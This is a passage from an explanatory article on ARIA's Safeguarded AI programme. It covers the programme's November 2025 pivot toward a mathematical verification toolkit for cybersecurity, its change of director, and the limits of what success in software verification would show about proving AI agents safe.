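Dalrymple led an attempt to put these ideas into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Nora Ammann writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original plan of early 2024 was to demonstrate frontier AI's economic value in business- and safety-critical fields. The programme changed direction in November 2025 because, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI systems had improved so quickly that it made more sense to broaden the programme's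 mathematical toolkit than to invest in specialised AI systems that could use it. ARIA has cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow for such systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, he has become a technical adviser, and ARIA now concentrates on the toolkit and its use in cybersecurity.

ARIA says it is as convinced of the programme's vision as before, and it attributes the new plan to progress in AI, not to doubts about world models. Still, cybersecurity is a comparatively favourable place to try the method, because much of what a proof has to describe there is software. If the toolkit succeeds, that will be good evidence that software can be verified against attack, but weaker evidence that anyone can model a patient or a market well enough to guarantee an agent's safety.
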